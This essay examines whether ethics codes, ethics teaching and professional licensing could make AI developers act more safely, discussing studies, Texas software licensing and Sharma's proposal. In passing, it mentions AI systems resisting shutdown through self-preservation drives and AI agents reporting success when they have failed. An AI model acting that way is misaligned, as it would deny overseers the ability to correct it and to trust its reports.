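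They also do not show how much of the benefit comes from enforcement itself. A company that punishes breaches of its code probably has managers who care about ethics in other ways too, such as in whom they hire and promote. Unless researchers assign enforcement at random, it is hard to separate its effect from the effect of having such managers. The experiments on engineers and online players do not help answer this question, because none of them penalized participants for breaking the code or the promise.

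Kaptein (2009) argues in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* that researchers should look beyond whether a company has a code. He proposes five other factors that could determine a code's effect on misconduct, including its content and how often the company communicates about it. By that standard, McNamara's participants had a poor introduction to the ACM code. They read it once, presented in the name of a fictional company, and only 63 of the 168 had known beforehand that ACM had a code.

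Schell-Busey recommends starting with persuasion and using penalties only when persuasion fails. She takes the idea from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who pictures regulation as a pyramid with persuasion at its wide base and sanctions above it. AI already has codes and published principles at the base, but most of the sanctions above them are missing.

A company's own code is also weak because the company can suspend it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors used their authority to waive parts of its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code and whether they have exempted any senior managers from it.

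## Does teaching ethics and safety to technologists change what they do?

Ethics teaching makes computing students more interested in ethical questions and more confident that they can handle them, at least for a few months. Nobody knows whether it changes what they build later, because hardly anyone has studied what they do once they start work. The best evidence that an ethics class can change behaviour at all comes from philosophy students, who bought less meat on campus after studying the case against eating it.

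### What computing students learn

Computing students have traditionally studied ethics in a separate course, if they studied it at all. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 33% of universities required an ethics course. Separate courses on AI ethics are becoming popular, according to Higher Ed Dive. In one at the University of Florida, students play roles at a technology company, such as budget manager and ethicist, and discuss the risks of releasing a product without enough testing. Some of these courses accept people with little computing background, so they train users and auditors of AI as well as its builders.

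Critics of separate ethics courses think these courses teach students to see ethics as outside their real work. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme therefore puts short ethics modules inside technical courses, and Stanford, Toronto and Northeastern have similar programmes. Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (2025) describes a Harvard module on deepfakes (realistic but fake images, video or audio) for a computer vision course. Students consider how deepfakes damage trust and what new technology might restore it. In a Northeastern machine learning course, students compare philosophical accounts of fairness before they turn to the mathematics. The two are connected because a hiring program often can't both accept equal shares of men and women and hold everyone to the same cut-off score.

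An ethics module may take only one or two class sessions, so a department can add it without dropping a course. At the University of Toronto, computing courses with ethics modules had more than 8,000 enrolments in one year. *Society Needs Higher Education to Train Ethical Technologists* (Jumadinova, 2025) describes how Allegheny College put ethics exercises into every computing course it offers.

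The main professional societies support ethics teaching in CS2023, their joint guidelines for computing degrees. They ask universities to teach students how computing and society influence each other and what part students themselves play. They also expect every student to learn a substantial amount about AI, whereas the 2013 edition included no AI in its most basic tier of required hours.

The guidelines are only advice, but accreditation is a firmer requirement. According to *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024), an accredited computing programme must equip its students to make informed judgements in this area. But people can build AI without an accredited degree, or any degree at all.

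The newest proposals respond to AI tools that write routine code. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) came out of two workshops that the National University of Singapore and Google held in November 2025 and January 2026, one mainly for academics and the other for students and recent graduates. It recommends that degrees spend less time on writing code and more on specifying what a program should do and verifying that it does. Ethics would be taught through "breadcrumbs", small exercises in lectures, assignments and exams across all four years. Students would learn, for example, to find bias in training data and to judge whether AI-written code is reliable enough for a safety-critical system. The participants had chosen to attend, and nobody has yet tested their proposals.

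Courses in AI safety cover different topics. One is *scalable oversight*, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Another is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals are. A student could do well in a module on fair hiring software without learning about either. Fellowships such as Cambridge's ERA:AI train people who want to work on these problems.

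### From noticing a danger to acting on it

Ethics teaching could make AI safer if it helps an engineer notice a danger, know what to do about it, and be willing to do it. In the engineering failures described earlier, people failed at different steps. At the Hyatt Regency, nobody did the calculation that would have revealed the weak connections. Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew their software cheated on emissions tests and carried on when a supervisor told them to, so teaching them more about the tests would not have helped.

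Most embedded modules concentrate on teaching students to notice ethical problems. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues explain in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that Northeastern designed its modules to counter beliefs its teachers often met in class. Many students thought technology was a neutral tool and only its users could do wrong. Others expected a compliance department to deal with moral problems later, or assumed anything legal was acceptable. A student with any of these beliefs has little reason to look for dangers in her own design.

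But people can also fail to notice a moral problem in their own work that they would recognise at once in someone else's. Abdalla and colleagues describe research on "ethical fading", in which people drift into unethical choices while believing that they are keeping to their principles. Euphemisms make this easier. An engineer who would refuse to hide a failed safety test might agree to "defer a known issue". The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who coined the term "ethical fading", argue that such decisions don't come from a lack of ethics education, which would mean that more lectures on moral theory will do little to prevent them.

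Students may also learn the material without being able to use it. *Integration of Engineering Ethics* reports on one attempt to add ethics to engineering courses. Students said in surveys that the lectures had improved their ability to deal with ethical issues, and they remembered the content well immediately afterwards, but they did poorly when they had to apply it. In another study, summarised by Abdalla and colleagues, students taking a computing ethics course had to decide what to do in invented situations, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline. Few mentioned the ethical theories they had been taught.

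Technical safety skills may be easier to teach than the willingness to challenge a superior. Midwives who learned to keep their hands clean could prevent infections without defying anyone. Similarly, an engineer who knows how to verify AI-written code can catch a dangerous fault as part of her ordinary work. The Singapore proposals are promising for this reason, although a skilled tester may still have to give her manager unwelcome news.

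Ethics teaching seems to give the least attention to students' willingness to act. Abdalla and colleagues looked at ethics syllabuses from the six universities that supplied most of their survey respondents. The syllabuses covered professional standards, wider social responsibilities and, in several cases, past scandals, but only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities.

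### Confidence rises, then fades

The best-known evaluation of embedded ethics comes from Toronto, where Diane Horton and colleagues added two ethics sessions about COVID-19 contact-tracing software to a programming course in early 2021. Each student argued for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health official or someone who cared most about privacy. The researchers compared 217 students in this course with 624 in another programming course without ethics sessions.

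All the students answered six questions about their interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it, for a maximum score of 42. According to Somerset's *Notes on : 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, the taught students' average rose from 28.1 to 32.4, while the others' barely moved, from 27.9 to 28.2. The taught students thus gained about two-thirds of a point more per question, which is a lot for two sessions. However, the researchers did not assign students to the courses at random, and women made up 24% of the taught group but 38% of the other.

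A 2023 follow-up suggests that the effect fades but is easy to renew. Scores fell between terms, and another module in the next term brought them back to their earlier level. Students who had several modules in the same term gained no more than those who had one. On the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page, the team concludes that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes positive. That would suit departments with crowded timetables, but the drop in scores between terms suggests that the effect may also fade after graduation, when the modules stop.

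For Northeastern's evaluation, Kopec and colleagues surveyed students in five computing courses in autumn 2021, before and after modules of one or two class sessions. The evaluation had no comparison group of students who weren't taught the modules. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, which kept them from picking whichever results looked best. Of 416 students, 189 completed both surveys properly. Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

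| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| It is important to consider the moral implications of each design choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that is fully legal is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident that I only wanted to study computing or something close to it | 3.63 | 3.71 |

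The last statement served as a check because it concerned the past, which a module on ethics should not have changed answers about. The answers still rose by 0.08, as did agreement that moral implications matter. The shifts on values in design and on the law were significantly larger than the shift on the check, so the modules probably changed some attitudes.

Even before the course, students agreed strongly that they should consider the moral implications of their choices, and 64% of them gave the highest possible rating. Professional developers gave similar answers in McNamara's experiment on the ACM code, but two in five of them were willing to write software to cheat a pollution test. Few students may need a course to persuade them to care about ethics.

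Students also tend to say that ethics teaching has helped them. Students at Northeastern gave an average rating of 4.03 to the statement that the module had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers. They gave only 2.58 to the claim that it had made them better programmers, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. At Harvard, 85% of students said that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered.

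However, confidence is a poor guide to ability. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* cites a trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved since, but the trial shows how badly skilled people can misjudge their own work. The programmers could have checked their belief by timing themselves, but a student has no comparable way to check whether she would recognise an ethical problem.

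In 2024 the Toronto team studied students who had gone on to work placements in industry or research. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative says the results suggest that modules helped them recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. This is the most direct evidence from the embedded programmes on whether teaching changes what technologists do. But the students were reporting on their own conduct, and the team says the question needs further study.

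### Does a whole degree help?

Even if a module works, the rest of the degree may counteract it. The sociologist Erin Cech (2014) surveyed engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked how important matters such as ethical responsibilities and the consequences of technology were to them as engineers. Their concern for public welfare declined during their education. The degree may not be the cause, since people in their early twenties may become less idealistic whatever they study. But the decline suggests that an attitude measured in the week after a module may not last until the student starts work.

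Cech's students began their degrees well before embedded modules became popular. Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, asked some of the same questions of 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, China and the Netherlands. Students who had encountered ethics in courses on other subjects had 1.76 times the odds of rating professional and ethical responsibilities higher. Students who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course rated them no higher than anyone else.

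This apparent support for embedded modules may reflect which students had taken them. The University of Pittsburgh supplied 1,040 of the 1,675 responses, and a student's country made more difference to the answers than any kind of teaching. Responses from first-year students also can't show whether the decline Cech found still happens, because that decline occurred later in the degree.

### Better scores on ethics tests

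Researchers in other fields have evaluated ethics teaching for longer, and their results vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) pooled 26 evaluations of courses for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. A 2017 analysis of 66 studies with 10,069 participants found sizeable benefits and concluded that courses had improved considerably in the previous decade. But *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, which pooled 25 programmes, found minimal effects on ethical awareness, perceptions and behaviour.

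The contrast between science and business may come from the subject matter. The rules on plagiarism and the treatment of human subjects are definite, and a test can measure whether a researcher has learned them. Business courses more often deal with conflicts between profit and other people's interests, where students may know the right answer but dislike it. Many of the ethical problems AI engineers face are likely to be conflicts of this kind.

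An average across studies can also hide which results improved. *Effective strategies for research integrity training* reviewed 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020 and concluded that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately. A course may teach people many facts without improving their decisions, and a single combined score would make it look moderately good at both. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, in *How Do We Know What Works?*, accept that ethics training has a positive effect on average but stress how much the effect varies between programmes.

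Some of the apparent benefit may come from taking the same test twice. Researchers gave engineering students at the Georgia Institute of Technology a standard test of moral reasoning at the beginning and end of term. One group took a full ethics course, a second took an engineering course with an ethics module, and a third had no ethics teaching. Neither taught group improved significantly more than the untaught one. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to familiarity with the test. An evaluation without an untaught group would have wrongly credited that improvement to the teaching.

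*Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* evaluates a course on corporate influence over science whose effect on participants' stated intentions soon weakened. Its statistics imply that only 16 people took part. Their knowledge of the subject rose sharply, and their typical rating of how likely they were to accept corporate funding fell from 3 to 2. The rating was back at 3 by the follow-up survey, although some participants still gave lower answers than at the start. Participants also became more confident that they could manage the risks of corporate money, and that increase lasted. This may not be an improvement, since a researcher who feels sure that a sponsor can't influence her has less reason to turn the sponsor down.

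### Choosing a job and choosing lunch

A computing student's first big ethical decision about work may be where to apply. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and based most of their results on the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form.

In the survey, they ranked what mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01. Workplace culture, which came fifth, averaged 4.09. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

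The survey then checked each person's answers for conflicts. For example, someone who objected to military work but had applied to a company with military contracts was told about those contracts and asked whether this changed anything. Of the people with such a conflict, 55% said they were now less likely to apply to the company.

Many gave practical reasons for going ahead. Some said they badly needed a job, and one said they would "take internships from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others pointed out that the company would hire somebody else. About a fifth of those whose minds had not changed said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns.

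The survey can't show whether ethics teaching failed, because everyone in it had been at an institution that taught ethics, which left no untaught group for comparison. Without the teaching, the share put off by a conflict might have been only 30%, or the same 55%. Graduates who rank ethics low may also still have firm limits. A graduate who puts pay first when comparing ordinary employers may still refuse to work for one she considers monstrous.

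The results may even make computing students as a whole look better than they are, since people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than those who don't. Respondents who said they were less likely to apply were reporting an intention, and nobody checked whether they withdrew their applications.

The survey does show that students underestimate how much their peers care about ethical problems. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the typical view in their field. An engineer who believes that no colleague shares her worry is less likely to raise it. A lecturer could correct this in ten minutes by polling the class and showing the results, which might make students more willing to speak up than another case study would.

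Unlike the job-search survey, an experiment published in 2020 by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had a comparison group. The researchers assigned students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

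Before the classes, 52% of purchases of about $5 or more in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The receipts recorded what students bought, so this is evidence of changed behaviour, the third of the four levels. However, the students could have eaten more meat at home, and the researchers could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion had caused the change.

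The experiment shows that ethics classes can change what people do. But a student can skip meat at lunch on her own, giving up almost nothing, and she can choose again the next day. An engineer who turns down a job or objects to a release may lose a great deal of money and may not prevent anything. She also needs her employer's cooperation, as Boisjoly did before the Challenger launch. The result transfers best to choices that are similarly easy and frequent, such as running one more test or writing down a failure that a colleague would have left out. Such choices matter in AI development, and a company could count them.

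### Do researchers worry less because they know less?

Some people in AI safety think many technologists are unconcerned about catastrophic risks simply because they have never studied them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to test this. Many did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

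Those who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a short course for machine learning researchers could change many minds.

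The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The 15% who trusted the off switch were about four people. Only about a tenth of the researchers Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

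Worry could also lead to knowledge. A researcher who becomes alarmed about AI will probably read about it and soon come across both terms. A third factor could also produce both the worry and the knowledge. About 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, and most of them came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which presumably attracts people who are already worried and then teaches them the vocabulary. Even a few such people in a sample of 111 could account for much of a correlation this small.

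Many of the experts who did not know the term "instrumental convergence" also seem to have had the idea. Most were unfamiliar with the term, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey measured familiarity with terms, which a researcher can lack while still understanding why a machine might resist being switched off.

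Field's survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on teaching. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who takes the danger seriously, and another was a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. For comparison, some participants read a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor human extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant.

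This counts somewhat against the idea that researchers only need to hear the arguments, but it is far from decisive. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and with groups that small the study could reliably detect only a large effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor proxy for a course. The meat experiment gave students a discussion as well as an article, and it analyzed receipts from several hundred students.

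A fairer test would use a safety course with more qualified applicants than places. The organisers could admit people by lottery, then compare those admitted with those turned away a year later. They should compare what people had done, such as the tests they had run and the dangers they had reported, because graduates of the course would know which answers the organisers wanted on a questionnaire. There seems to be no published trial of this kind.

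## Could AI developers be licensed like doctors or engineers?

A legislature could require AI developers to hold a licence, but this would have little effect unless companies needed a licence-holder's approval to release a model. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and few people applied, largely because almost nobody needed the licence to work. A compulsory scheme might do better, but its designers would have to decide what an AI developer must know, who is responsible for a model built by hundreds of people and many AI agents, and how to treat models from countries that don't require a licence.

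### How Sharma's licence would work

Sharma proposes a federal licensing board, since AI products cross state lines. Anyone who builds AI for commercial use would need a licence. Academic researchers and volunteers on open-source projects would be exempt, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would decide which jobs count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but compiling the data or testing the result might not. The board could add lower tiers of licence later, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do.

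To qualify, engineers would have to prove their competence and hold a degree with compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which very few AI degrees require today. They would then have to follow detailed technical standards as well as a code of ethics. Sharma would model these standards on the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public comment. Sharma finds the ACM code sparse by comparison.

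Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. A tribunal would investigate and could impose penalties ranging from fines and compulsory retraining to loss of the licence. Medical boards often lack the staff to do this well, so Sharma wants the AI board to be well funded. She suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, and filling half the board's seats with people who are not practising AI engineers.

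Victims could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with her, and no contract could take that right away. The standards could require her to record her design decisions, as doctors keep notes, so that a victim could find out what went wrong. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for reckless work.

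Her best example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, some within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, and researchers traced the failures to basic errors in training and testing. Under her scheme, an engineer who approved such a tool without proper tests could lose their livelihood. Testing a medical model on suitable data may be the closest equivalent in AI to a midwife washing her hands, because engineers can learn it in a course and inspectors can check it.

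### Why she would not rely on rules for companies

Sharma's main reason is competition. Several large companies had technology like ChatGPT but held it back because they worried about false answers, bigotry and worse. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT, caution cost them money, so they released their own. The voluntary promises they later made to the White House contained no objective standard that anyone could hold them to.

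She expects regulators to struggle too. They can't match the industry's salaries, so they lack experts, and their rules go out of date. For example, American and European rules singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, although less powerful models were already causing harm. Rules that are expensive to follow can also protect the biggest firms from new competitors. Lawsuits are difficult for other reasons. The harm may be spread thinly over many people, and it may be impossible to show how the model caused it.

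Engineers, by contrast, know what is happening inside their companies and when a product is causing harm, as Sharma points out in Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. An engineer who left to start her own firm would also keep her personal licence, whereas licensing companies would tie talented people to the companies that had a licence.

These are good reasons to add a licence to other rules, and Sharma accepts that regulation and lawsuits still have a role. But the same reasons give less support for expecting a licence to succeed where regulation fails. Congress would have to create the board, fund it and protect it from the industry's lobbyists, and Sharma objects to regulation on the grounds that the government does these things badly.

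### What medicine has that AI development lacks

The best-known comparison between medicine and AI development is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 organisations and partnerships had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine because of four other things that AI development lacks. The last column of the table covers whether a licensing law could provide them.

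| What medicine has | What AI development has | Could a licensing law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient first | Companies and staff whose main duty is to shareholders | The duty, but not the shared aim |
| Centuries of debate about what makes a good doctor | Staff from many disciplines with no common tradition | No |
| Proven ways to turn principles into daily practice | Methods that researchers have tried mainly in universities | Only after someone has developed them |
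| Boards and courts that can end a career or compensate a victim | Societies that can expel a member, who keeps her job | Yes |

The hardest problem is that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A doctor usually knows whose interests come first, but an engineer who builds a hiring program has to consider the employer who buys it and the applicants it picks and rejects. A duty to "the public" gives her no way to choose between them, and she may never learn how her decisions affected them. If the program fails, Mittelstadt adds, investigators can rarely trace the failure to one person.

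Sharma replies that medicine did not begin with these advantages either. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and carried on. Doctors pushed for licences partly because many patients were suing them. The history of the midwives and of Flexner's reforms supports her, since licensing laws helped raise standards that were not yet widespread. But doctors in 1850 already treated patients in person, so her reply does not address the first row of the table.

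Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He objects to the belief that principles are enough, and he finds it odd that governments license people in positions of public trust but not those who build machines to replace them. He also warns that professional ethics directs attention to bad individuals and away from bad business models. This warning applies to Sharma's scheme as much as to any code of ethics.

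### What would a court compare her work with?

A malpractice case needs a standard for judging the engineer, and in *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) finds little agreement about engineers' duties. American courts use two tests, which Choi explained earlier in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021). In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can decide that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer, the jury may ask only whether the defendant followed practices that others in the profession accept, a test lawyers call customary care.

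Suppose every company that sells software for reading chest scans tests it on patients from a single hospital, and one product then misses tumours at other hospitals. If the engineer were sued, a jury applying the ordinary negligence standard could find that any sensible person would have tried a second hospital. She would win under a customary care standard because she did what her peers do.

A licence could make some victims worse off. Sharma presents customary care as a way to protect engineers from juries who don't understand their work. According to Jotwell's review of Choi's article, customary care would give AI ethics principles legal force, while the ordinary test might expose developers to far more liability. Sharma's scheme would help victims only if the profession's own standards were strict. She thinks they would be, but engineers whom the standards could ruin would help write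 them.

So far, every court that has considered the question has refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, from 1992, the judge listed features of a profession that programmers lacked, including a licence and a system of discipline. Sharma concludes that courts will not apply customary care to AI engineers until those engineers are licensed. Choi considers the judge's list a relic of early sociology, which tried to separate gentlemen's occupations from everyone else's. He argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for professional status, and that courts should consider whether the work depends on uncertain judgement, whether bad outcomes are bound to happen, and whether society needs the service anyway. Sharma is probably right about what courts will do, whether or not they should adopt Choi's criteria.

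Choi thinks ordinary software meets his three conditions but doubts that AI does. He says an AI developer makes relatively few choices, mostly about data and settings, and can measure errors more easily than a programmer can. Experts may therefore come to agree on one standard, in which case the ordinary test would be enough. He also wrote that society did not yet depend on AI. For now he favours strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful she was. American lawyers in the 1930s took a similar view of aviation, which they classed as ultrahazardous.

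The claim about dependence was debatable in 2024 and is harder to defend now. His account of the work also fits a chest-scan tool better than a general-purpose model, whose developers must judge how millions of strangers will use it. Still, strict liability is a serious alternative to licensing. It doesn't require an exam, a board or agreement about good practice, and if the law holds the company liable, the company can't escape by blaming an engineer. But someone must still prove that the model caused the harm.

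On standards, Sharma argues that the field should be organised because it is immature. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work, and accountants had to improvise when cryptocurrency appeared. The threat of malpractice suits might push engineers to agree on minimum standards. Agreement is plausible for habits such as keeping records, testing on separate data and reporting every failure, which should stay useful from one model to the next. It is less plausible for tests of particular dangers, which could be outdated by the time engineers agreed on them. The psychiatrists needed six years for their manual, and six years ago the model that impressed people was GPT-3.

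### Texas tries it with software

The Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a branch of the profession in June 1998. In Speed, *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, a board official describes two privileges that licence-holders gained. They could use the title "engineer" without restriction, and they could offer engineering services. Programmers who worked for software companies did not need either privilege.

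The board asked ACM and IEEE's computer society to help design an exam, and ACM appointed an advisory panel. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article defending ACM's later decisions, the panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, and they replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that no test could do that. An engineer can check a building's plans against a building code, but no such code existed for programs. ACM's council opposed licensing in May 1999, and in June 2000 it left the joint committee with IEEE's computer society because it thought the committee had become too involved in the Texas scheme.

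ACM also suspected the engineering bodies of wanting to extend their control to software. These bodies earn fees from licences, and programming was attracting people that the older branches of engineering did not. In Canada, engineering associations had sued a university for teaching software engineering outside its engineering faculty. But ACM had an interest too, since consultants among its readers would have needed the licence.

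On the other side, Parnas (2002) argued in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft and medical devices, and that engineers used it to design other critical products. If the public needs protection from a badly designed valve, it seems to need the same protection from a badly designed program that replaces the valve.

An ACM task force on safety-critical software unanimously rejected the engineering licence as impractical and ineffective, as its chairs reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002). Every applicant would have had to pass a general exam that included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so all the questions were multiple choice, a poor way to find out whether someone can build a safe control system. Each exam took about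 three years to update. There was no agreed body of knowledge about safety-critical software to test, and nearly everyone who wrote such software would have been exempt.

Few engineers obtained the licence. In May 2002 the Texas board's website listed 44 engineers with software as their specialty, although experienced applicants could still skip the exams. Kennedy and Vardi (2002) judged in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that after four years the licence had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it. Both professors had been sceptical from the start, but the small number of licences supports their judgement.

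Texas stopped licensing software engineers without an exam in 2006. Applicants then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering until a national software exam began in 2013. According to NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, 81 candidates took the software exam over five sittings. NCEES dropped it after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam.

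### Did licensing fail, or did nobody need it?

Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards do not regulate the work. IEEE-USA blamed the general exam that candidates had to pass first, for which many competent software engineers had no preparation. Both explanations are probably right. Many chemical engineers also work for companies that are exempt from licensing, yet hundreds of them took their exam, so the exemption can't fully explain the low turnout among software engineers. Chemical engineers were better prepared for the general exam because their degrees had covered some of its subjects, such as thermodynamics.

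Texas offered software developers an optional title, and they could earn just as much without it. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary licence for AI developers would attract almost nobody. It doesn't show what would happen under a law that stopped a company from releasing a model without a licence-holder's signature, because Texas never tested a compulsory licence for people who write dangerous software.

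ACM's objection to the exam is more serious, because a compulsory exam can be as useless as an optional one. But the panel asked for a test whose passers would never endanger the public, and no medical exam could meet that standard. Supporters of licensing AI engineers ask for less, and one article in Lawfare describes "do no harm" as an ideal, not a promise about outcomes. The laws on midwives saved lives with requirements as modest as basic instruction from a nurse. It would be fairer to ask whether licence-holders would make noticeably fewer dangerous mistakes than other developers, but nobody has the data to answer that.

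ACM and Sharma disagree largely about timing. Some members of ACM's panel had hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but the council decided that the likely harm outweighed the possible good. Sharma shares those panel members' hope. The history of medicine gives her some support, but medical reformers around 1900 could draw on recent discoveries about germs, while AI safety has nothing as well established to teach.

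### Who signs for a frontier model?

Knight and Leveson asked who would need a licence on a large software project, where different people write the requirements, the code and the tests, and others manage them. The answer is simpler in construction, where only the person who authorises the plans must be licensed, however many others worked on them. Sharma would do the same for AI and make the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). She takes the principle from the American Society of Civil Engineers' ruling on the Hyatt Regency collapse.

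It is much harder for one professional to vouch for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Suppose 400 people work on one for eight months. One team filters the data, another runs the training, a third tests whether the model will help with cyberattacks, and the head of releases signs off. A structural engineer who doubts a beam can recalculate the load on it, but the head of releases has no equivalent calculation to check. As Mittelstadt notes, often nobody fully understands such a system or can predict what it will do.

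AI agents may also have done some of the work, for example by writing most of the code and monitoring the training runs while the staff set the tasks and read the results.

An AI agent can't usefully hold a licence because it has no livelihood to lose, so a person would have to answer for its work. Engineering law already has a rule for delegated work. The Missouri law in the Hyatt case let an engineer seal only work that she had done or immediately supervised. If a researcher sets 50 agents to work in the evening and reads their summaries in the morning, it is doubtful that she has immediately supervised their work. But checking every line would use up most of the time the agents save.

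A workable rule would probably require more checking where mistakes are more dangerous. An agent could draw the charts for a report with little oversight, but a person should read the code that decides whether a model has passed a safety test. An agent's overall success rate would be only a partial guide to where checks are needed. A failure that the agent reports wastes only a few hours, so the person signing off on the work needs to know how often the agent fails but reports success.

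It would also help to split the signature among several licensed leaders. Each could sign for one part, such as data, training, testing or security, and a chief signer could answer for how the parts fit together. The Hyatt walkway collapse showed that someone has to be responsible for the connections between parts. The chief signer would certify that the test report is complete and that people checked the agents' work as the standards require. A tribunal could later determine whether those statements were true. No signer would certify that the model is safe, because nobody knows whether it is.

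The signer could become a scapegoat. A company could give the job to someone junior, rush her, and let her lose her licence when something goes wrong, while the managers who set the deadline keep their jobs. The law would have to punish the company too, to avoid what Mittelstadt warns against.

### Ways around the licence

The first gap is that Sharma's proposal covers commercial products but exempts research, so a company that was only testing a model, or using it only for its own research, might not need a licensed engineer. This hardly matters for a faulty diagnostic tool, which harms nobody until a hospital uses it, but a model that can attack other computers may do damage during a test. A licence meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI would have to apply from the start of training, and Sharma's comparison with laboratory medicine would no longer hold.

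Work could also move abroad, because a model, unlike a bridge, can be built in one country and sold in another over the internet. Opponents of the Texas licence warned that firms would leave the state. A member of the board's advisory committee knew of none that had by 2002, but the Texas rule exempts companies and so gives them no reason to leave, whereas a compulsory American licence for developers would. Congress could reduce the incentive by requiring a licensed developer to sign every model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. This would protect American customers of law-abiding companies, but would do nothing about a criminal who uses a foreign model.

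Licensing is even harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Sharma suggests that the profession could forbid its members to publish highly capable ones, which would prevent Meta from ordering its engineers to do so. The ban would bind engineers at American companies but not developers in China or France, and Sharma's own rules would exempt volunteers who modify a published model.

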